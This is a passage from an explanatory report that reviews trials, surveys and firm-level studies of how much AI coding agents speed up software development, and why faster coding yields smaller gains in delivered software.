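| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR considers it a larger problem that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

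Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show that AI saves no time.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason developers refused. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the ones going badly, the average time without AI came out too low.

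Timing had become harder as well. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on an unrelated one while they waited. Counting the whole period makes the agent look slow, but counting only the minutes the developer spent on the agent's task ignores the wait. METR considers its times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

METR concludes that AI was probably making these developers faster by early 2026, and by more than its estimates suggest, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that was misleading in the first trial. The argument from the tasks developers held back is stronger, because it doesn't depend on developers judging their own speed accurately. It requires only that these tend to be the tasks on which AI actually helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's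 late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data. The speedup was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant spent eight hours of active work making the same program run faster. With Fable 5, they reached in about 4.4 hours the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone used AI, the study doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without it.

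### A laboratory task in about half the time

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) found a large speedup with a much simpler tool than a coding agent. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat window connected to Qwen3-32B, an open model, with its reasoning turned off. One task was to turn a percentage into a grade. The code had to pass the researchers' tests.

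Participants took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that programming took 91% longer without the model, with an interval from about 51% to 144%. This percentage is relative to the time with the model, while METR's figures are relative to the time without it, so they can't be compared directly. On METR's scale, the adjusted estimate is a 48% reduction in time, and the unadjusted averages give a 41% reduction.

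Why would a small model in a chat window halve the time when a full agent had slowed METR's developers down? The experiments differ in several ways:

| | METR's trial | Laboratory experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | A real bug fix or feature, about two hours | One method, about 25 minutes by hand |
| Knowledge of the code | Five years on average | None |
| Where the requirements were | Partly in the developers' heads | Mostly in a short description |
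| When the clock stopped | After a colleague's review | When the tests passed |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −48% |

Task length matters because writing code is most of the work in a short, self-contained task. A longer task in a million-line project also includes finding where to make the change, testing it, and satisfying a reviewer. Writing code faster doesn't shorten those steps.

Someone who has known a project for five years can do the work by hand quickly, but with a model they have to spend time explaining what they already know. Becker and colleagues found that the developers in their study were slowed more on the tasks they knew best. The laboratory participants had no such advantage over the model. In the shop, the developer who wrote `total_sales` could fix its loop before an agent had finished reading the file, while a newcomer might well save time by asking the agent.

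This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment has varied only task length or only the developer's familiarity with the code. The participants also differed, and a student who is slow at Java has more time to save.

Developers may also lose some of the saved time when they return to the code later. After the programming, Oertel and colleagues planted four errors in each piece of code and asked participants to find them. People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves and 80% in code they had produced with the model, and they took about 30 seconds longer on the code produced with the model. That delay is small compared with the ten minutes saved, but these were tiny programs that the participants had seen within the same session, and a real project may need somebody to understand the code many times over several years.

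### Speed, value and hours saved

Far more evidence comes from surveys, which are cheap to run and can cover current tools. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

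The gap arises partly because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works the other 36 hours as usual. The same work would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they would have skipped the website, and may have lost very little.

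METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count their time in this way and therefore overestimate their gains. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who said in August 2025 that Claude had raised their productivity by 50% on average. They used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of that work wouldn't have happened otherwise.

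Those answers allow a rough calculation, though Anthropic didn't design the questions to be combined. If output rose from 100 units to 150, and 27% of 59% of that output was work that nobody would otherwise have done, the new work comes to about 24 units. The remaining gain is 26%, or about half of what people reported. The new work includes documentation, tests and small repairs that make later work easier, but it also includes "nice-to-have" tools, and the time spent on those shouldn't be counted as time saved.

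The average also doesn't show that some people lost time. Anthropic found that, for some kinds of task, answers clustered at opposite ends, and some employees said they spent significantly more time when they used Claude. They mostly blamed having to debug and clean up its code, and having to understand code they hadn't written.

### Ten hours saved, and a few more commits

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what engineers did as well as what employees said. The researchers matched weekly use of coding agents with commits for 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, over five weeks in the summer of 2026. They measured use in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes and that its provider bills for.

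When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits, with an interval of roughly 2% to 25%. In weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light ones. Token use is therefore a very poor measure of productivity, although some companies have ranked their engineers by it.

In a separate anonymous survey at the same company, technical staff reported that a coding agent had saved them time in 91% of evaluations, with a median saving of ten hours in the past week. This is compatible with the commit results because the survey covers all uses of the agents, and in 89% of evaluations people had used the agent for something other than code, such as research, planning or analysing data. Those who used it only for coding reported a median saving of three hours, compared with ten for those who reported two or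 more other kinds of use. When asked what their week's work with the agent had been worth, 59% chose experiments and learning that had not yet brought any tangible value, so at least some of the ten hours may come from work like the academic's website.

Commit counts are a flawed measure of output because they leave out reviews, design work and anything written up in a document, and because an engineer can split one change into several commits. Engineers also chose when to use the agents, so the 10% figure doesn't measure the effect of making them use agents more.

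The hours question covered only the time that the respondent's own use of the tool had saved them or added to their work. More than half of the staff who answered a different question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. If one engineer saves an hour by sending an overbuilt pull request and a colleague spends an extra hour reading it, the survey records an hour saved.

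### From 68% to 26% in one year

InfoQ reports that the share of developers in Atlassian's survey who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. That drop is too large to be chance, since sampling error would be a few percentage points with samples of a thousand or more. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives the new figure as 25%, probably because of rounding.

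Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025. In 2026, according to Inside IT, it surveyed just over 1,100 practitioners and some 400 leaders around the world. A change in the mix of countries or jobs could explain some of the fall, but it would have to be drastic to explain 42 points.

The question's wording matters at least as much. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) asked how many hours a week developers saved on manual tasks in all their work, not just coding. The published answers range from "less than 4 hours" to "30+ hours", with no category for losing time. The 68% is the sum of the bands from 11 hours upwards, so it excludes anyone who saved exactly ten hours. If the 2026 figure includes them, the real fall was slightly larger.

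Atlassian has compared unlike questions before. Its 2025 report presents the 68% as a sizeable jump from 2024, but in 2024 it asked how much AI improved productivity, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Anyone relying on the latest fall would need to check that the two questionnaires asked the same thing.

Inside IT reports that 87% of developers in the 2026 survey said AI helped them write and ship code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing its output. It also reports that 72% saw more friction in their work than before AI, but this may be a misreading. InfoQ reports that 28% saw noticeably less friction, so the other 72% may include everyone who noticed no difference.

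### Whether the surveys can be compared

The last column shows how long the work done in a 40-hour week with AI would have taken without it, if the typical answer were right.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer | Hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed on their tasks | 3 times | 120 |
| METR, early 2026 | The same people | Value of their work | 1.4–2 times | 56–80 |
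| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 of its own staff | Overall productivity | 50% more | 60 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, summer 2026 | Technical staff at JetBrains | Hours one agent saved last week | 10 hours | 50 |
| Atlassian, 2025 | Developers in six countries | Weekly hours saved on manual tasks | 11–20 hours | 51–60 |

For value, the last column means the time needed to produce equally valuable work, not to repeat the same tasks. In METR's survey, the answer for the same people in the same month ranged from 56 to 120 hours depending on the question. This range is wider than the differences between companies, so comparing speed in one survey with hours saved in another would reveal very little about who gained more.

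None of the samples represents developers in general. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to respond. Anthropic surveyed people who build the product being assessed, and JetBrains and Atlassian both sell AI tools to developers.

There are also signs that people overestimate their gains. METR reviewed seven respondents who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about its 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, a month in which AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. The respondents and the trial's developers were different people doing different work, so the respondents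 may have been right, but we can't tell from what they remembered a year later.

The 2025 finding that developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points is a good reason to distrust reported gains. But it is a poor basis for adjusting other surveys, because it comes from 16 people using old tools, and METR knows of no other study that has timed a group of developers and also surveyed them on the same measure. METR's timed results moved towards a speedup between early and late 2025, while Atlassian's respondents reported smaller savings in 2026 than in 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but a fall in reported savings is not enough to show that the tools have stopped helping.

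### Timing a team's own work

A team can run a small version of METR's first trial, changed to address the problems in the later one. If four developers split about 40 tasks of up to two hours each, each developer would spend roughly half a working week on them.

1. Agree on the tasks before anything else, and write down what counts as finished. Include the ones that people would hate to do by hand. Leave out any that nobody would do without an agent.
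2. Have the developer who will do each task forecast how long it would take by hand.
3. Let a script flip the coin for each task and set the order. Nobody may swap or drop a task after seeing the result.
4. Work on one task at a time and run a clock from the first look at the request until the change is ready to merge. Count writing the request, waiting, reading the diff and making corrections. Add the reviewer's time, and any repairs in the following two weeks.
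5. Have the reviewer check, without knowing which tasks used an agent, that the change does what the task asked, and note any code that it didn't need.
6. Before anyone looks at the times, have each developer write down how much they think the agent saved.

The forecasts serve only to adjust for difficulty. For each task, calculate

*r* = ln(actual time ÷ forecast time by hand)

and then

change in time = *e*^(average *r* with the agent − average *r* without it) − 1

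If the average *r* is −0.10 with the agent and +0.12 without it, the difference is −0.22 and the agent cut the time by about 20%. Developers who always guess too high don't bias this result, because the coin flip spreads their guesses over both groups. They can bias a simple before-and-after estimate, which has no random assignment.

Tasks vary a great deal, so the result needs an interval. The standard error of the difference is

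√(*s*₁² ÷ *n*₁ + *s*₀² ÷ *n*₀)

where *s* is the standard deviation of *r* in each group and *n* the number of tasks. The interval in METR's first trial implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 20 tasks in each group, the standard error would then be 0.19, and a measured saving of 20% could be anything from a 45% saving to a 17% loss. Forty tasks are enough to detect an agent that halves the time. Detecting a 20% saving reliably would take more than 200, close to the number METR used, so a small team would have to keep the test going for months or pool its results with other teams.

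If a developer gives up on a task, the team should keep it in the results with the time spent so far and report how many abandoned tasks each group has. Dropping these tasks would repeat one of the problems in METR's second trial.

For developers who normally run several agents at once, the script can assign whole days, rather than single tasks, to work with or without agents. The team can then compare the forecast hours of the tasks finished on each kind of day. This includes the benefit of working in parallel, and developers don't have to divide their time among overlapping tasks when they record it. However, it gives fewer data points, and a task that runs into the next day has to count for the day it started.

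If developers refuse to work without an agent, the team can copy METR's pilot and compare two ways of using one, such as two models, or the same model with and without a new instruction file. This doesn't measure the total time agents save, but it answers the more practical question of which setup to use. Developers also have no reason to hold back the tasks on which agents help most, because they can use an agent for every task.

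## Checking whether faster coding yields more software

A timed trial measures how long a set of tasks took, but a team could do well in one and still deliver no more software than before. Its developers might finish coding sooner and then wait for a reviewer, or spend the spare hours having an agent build things nobody asked for. To find out whether faster coding leads to more software, companies would have to count what reaches users, but they more often count code because it is easier.

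### What overbuilding does to each count

One agent fixes the missing last day in `total_sales` by changing a single line and opens one pull request. Another changes 25 lines, adds a 60-line test file, and opens an extra pull request to tidy the tests. The overbuilding agent produced at least 85 times as many lines and twice as many pull requests, but the shop got the same corrected total from both.

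Token counts were a very poor guide to engineers' output at JetBrains, and they can grow very quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

| What to count | How overbuilding affects it | What else can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Raises it directly | Copied and automatically generated files count too |
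| Commits and pull requests | Raises them when the extra work arrives separately | A developer can split one change into ten |
| Resolved issues (tasks in a team's tracker) | Little direct effect | Teams can write smaller or easier issues |
| Releases (versions published for users) | Little direct effect | One release may hold a single fix and another fifty |
| Later corrections, such as reverts and follow-up fixes | Raises them if the extra code causes trouble | Harmless surplus code may stay for years |
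| Use by customers | No effect unless customers notice the extras | It depends on marketing and takes time to grow |

The measures lower in the table are closer to what a company wants, but they take longer to collect and vary more by chance. A team that publishes two releases a month would need a long time to detect a 20% improvement. Later corrections are worth tracking for longer than most teams track them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examines what still needs fixing after projects merge agents' pull requests, and who fixes it.

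Comparing AI users with non-users can overstate how much AI increases output. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, in which daily AI users produced about four times as much as non-users. But they produced only about 12% more than they themselves had a year earlier. Most of the fourfold difference therefore seems to reflect who chose to use AI every day, and GitClear's Bill Harding also attributes part of the 12% to this selection effect.

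### Seven hundred firms before and after agents

Chen and Stratton used data that track work from the first commit to the finished issue, collected by Jellyfish, a company whose software monitors engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, including code changes, meetings, and progress on tasks in the issue tracker Jira, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

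Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just adopted with those that adopted later or never. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. In its simplest form,

effect = change at the firms that adopted − change over the same months at firms that had not

Suppose developers at a firm that adopts agents go from 10 pull requests a month to 13, while those at a similar firm without agents go from 10 to 11. One of the three extra pull requests would probably have been made without agents, so the effect is two pull requests a month, or 20%.

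The method is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that when firms adopted AI depended largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot schemes, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, though a firm planning a busy year might also hurry its approvals.

| Measure | After AI assistants, which suggest code | After coding agents |
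|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Resolved issues and completed projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished output of more than 12%. A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the product, so code waiting for approval doesn't count. Chen and Stratton also checked whether developers took on larger issues after adopting agents, which would hide a gain. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

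Flat output could also be consistent with a productivity gain if fewer people produced it. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. But their estimate for engineers is imprecise and rules out only a fall in their employment of more than 13.8%, so output per engineer could still have risen somewhat.

If the amount of code rose by 30% and the number of resolved issues by at most 12%, the amount of code per resolved issue rose by at least 16% (1.30 ÷ 1.12 = 1.16). Overbuilding could explain this, but so could code stuck in review or work that nobody recorded as an issue.

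### Why the extra code waits for reviewers

Pull requests took longer to review after firms adopted agents. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the figures from Chen and Stratton's paper. Average review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The paper's abstract describes all three increases but doesn't include the numbers.

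Combining these averages gives a rough estimate of how many of the extra pull requests needed no requested changes. For every 100 pull requests before adoption, there were 123 afterwards, an increase of 23%. But the number that needed no requested changes rose by only about 6%, from 87 to about 92.

The extra lines mostly arrived in additional pull requests, and the average size of a pull request did not change significantly. Overbuilding therefore did not show up as larger pull requests, although a pull request of the same size may contain more unnecessary code.

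Chen and Stratton explain the pattern with a model in which coding produces pull requests, an intermediate product that people must review before it becomes finished software. AI can affect the number and quality of pull requests a developer produces. More pull requests mean more to review, and worse ones each take longer to review. Either effect can make finished software grow much more slowly than code.

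Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week and needs two hours per pull request, which is enough to review ten. If agents raise the number submitted from 10 to 12 a week, the reviewer still finishes ten and the queue grows by two a week. If each review also starts taking three hours, the reviewer finishes only six or seven, and the team delivers less than it did without agents unless somebody stops coding to help with reviews.

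Extra reviewers can handle more pull requests or worse ones, but each worse one takes more work to review, so the lasting remedy for poor quality is a better agent or a developer who checks its work before submitting it. Pull requests have stayed the same size while requested changes have increased, which suggests that quality is part of the problem.

Stricter review rules could also produce the same numbers. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated commits caused outages, their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code. Only one person was allowed to approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person could look at them about once a week. A wait like that would lengthen review times even if the code were excellent.

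### A threefold speedup that becomes 11%

Even without slow reviews, faster coding would bring a smaller overall gain, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a feature takes ten days: three for coding, two for review, and five for deciding what to build, trying it out and releasing it. If an agent makes the coding three times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the feature still takes eight days.

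| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | 3 days | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days | |
| Coding three times as fast | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | 8 days | 1.25 times |
| Review also grows by half | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | 9 days | 1.11 times |

The same calculation works for any share of the work. If coding is a fraction *p* of the total and becomes *s* times as fast, and review is a fraction *r* and grows by a fraction *g*, then

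new total = (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s* + *r* × *g*

Here that is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the original time. Without the last term, this is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. Even if coding took no time, the ten days would shrink only to seven, a speedup of 1.43 times. If the review time doubled, it would cancel the benefit of the threefold speedup in coding.

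The shares are invented, and a team should use its own. Many developers who say an agent makes them three times as fast may be right about the coding and still see little change in the delivery date. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but checking, code review and security work do.

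### Newer data, with a larger gain in output

Chen and Stratton revised their paper in November 2026, and the new version is somewhat more favourable to agents. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the new version's results, which cover 655 firms and run to August 2026. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same number of firms.

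| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the 12% that the August version had ruled out, so it is already too strong to say that agents produce more code without more finished work. Code still grew about three times as much as resolved issues, and by these figures each resolved issue involved about 27% more code. It is unclear why the estimate rose, because agents improved during the added months and firms had more time to adjust to them, but the sample of firms also changed.

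Firms also moved people from coding to review. The November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. About four in five firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Woodruff had expected overwhelmed reviewers to approve bad code, but changed his mind after reading the paper. Bug reports per developer did not rise significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching many of the problems. He also notes that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms paying for an analytics platform may be more careful than most.

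Chen and Stratton's model also projects output five years ahead. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, whereas if review speeds up as fast as coding, it rises by 341.4%. Five years is a long way to extrapolate when the tools change every few months. The gap between the projections is more informative than either figure because it shows how much the model's result depends on review.

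### Seventeen times the code and 1.3 times the releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked at individual developers instead of firms. It combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI tools, and separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own.

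The table shows the average activity of developers who had adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager could report very different gains by choosing different rows from this table. The same is true within one generation of tools. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

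Developers often try a new tool just as they begin a busy stretch of coding, which would make any tool look effective. To limit this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been similarly active over 12 weeks. Using the previous year also avoided comparing adopters with people whose AI use elsewhere went undetected. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The study is still observational, so some of the most enthusiastic adopters may have sped up for other reasons.

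Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's work with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. It is zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, and large when more of one can easily make up for less of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it.

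A standard formula for a stage with this elasticity is

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration. If AI doubles *A* and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If that output then enters another stage of the same kind, the gain shrinks to 9%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the first stage by only 26%. The measured gains in releases are larger than this example implies, partly because newer agents also help with later stages, such as preparing whole pull requests.

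Counting releases could miss some gains, since developers may now put more features into each release, and some projects started with agents may not have been released yet. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at use. The number of new apps rose on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, and changed little on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

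Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own staff, such as the shop's weekly report, which could be valuable without appearing in an app store.

Chen and Stratton found a far smaller increase in code. Their study counts a firm as an adopter even if many of its employees never use the agent, whereas Demirer and colleagues followed people who did. But in both studies, the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to finished software. O'Reilly describes something similar in 28 million automated workflows run through CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code. Developers were very active on separate working copies of their projects, but activity on the main versions was flat or falling.

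MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks. The rise in resolved issues between Chen and Stratton's two versions may be an early sign of that.

### When speed leaves complexity behind

All these counts cover fairly short periods, but surplus code can cause trouble much later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides earlier evidence. It compared 806 public projects that adopted the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not.

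In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. The increase had disappeared after two months. But warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed higher.

A further analysis linked rising warnings and complexity to slower work in later months. He and colleagues conclude that the projects lost part of their gain in speed because their code became harder to change. Complexity also rose by more than the extra activity could explain, which fits agents' tendency to add branches and checks that a task doesn't need.

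A burst might also fade for other reasons. A developer may adopt a new editor to build one large feature and then return to their usual pace, whatever the state of the code. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so one person's enthusiasm could greatly affect a project's output. He et al. also identified adopters by a Cursor configuration file in the repository, so some of the comparison projects may have used Cursor without having that file.

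The two-month figure comes from tools that are now old, so it is a poor forecast for current agents. It is still a good reason to keep measuring after the first month, because a team that counts resolved issues only for the month after adopting an agent could record a real gain and miss the slower work that follows.

### Two rewrites that would once have taken far longer

The strongest cases for large gains are single projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

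GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). After about three and a half months, the new version had more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

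Line counts are slightly better evidence for Bun than for Copilot. Bun's 535,000 lines are the size of the program that already existed, so the agent couldn't inflate them, while Copilot's 800,000 are what the agents produced and could include overbuilding. In both cases, the delivered program matters more than its length, and people can run it to see whether it works.

The time a team would have needed is still an estimate, but it could be far too high without erasing the gain. Suppose GitHub would have used five engineers for a year, or 60 months of work. If a month of work costs $20,000, a figure invented for this example, the engineer's time and the AI bill together equal about nine and a half months. The 60-month estimate would have to be more than six times too high for the rewrite to have saved nothing. Any time the supporting team spent would reduce that margin, and the public figures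 don't show how much time that was.

It is harder to know whether either company would have paid for the rewrite without agents. If neither would have, the project's value depends on whether the new version is faster, safer or easier to maintain than the old one.

A rewrite also suits agents unusually well. The old program defines most of what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results, so they can find many mistakes without reading every line. Google's sixfold gain, described earlier, came from a code migration, which has some of the same advantages. But an existing program doesn't guarantee a good result, as Ma and colleagues found in their table-rebuilding experiment.

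The earlier formula shows how much the type of work matters. Suppose an agent makes coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes. A rewrite that is 90% coding would get done 5.3 times as fast, but an ordinary feature that is 30% coding would get done only 1.4 times as fast. So the Bun port is consistent with Chen and Stratton's results.

Some everyday tasks are small rewrites. If the shop wants to replace an old sales spreadsheet with a program, an agent could do most of the work, and the owner could check it well by running last year's figures through both and comparing the results. The weekly report can't be checked this way because there is nothing to compare it with.
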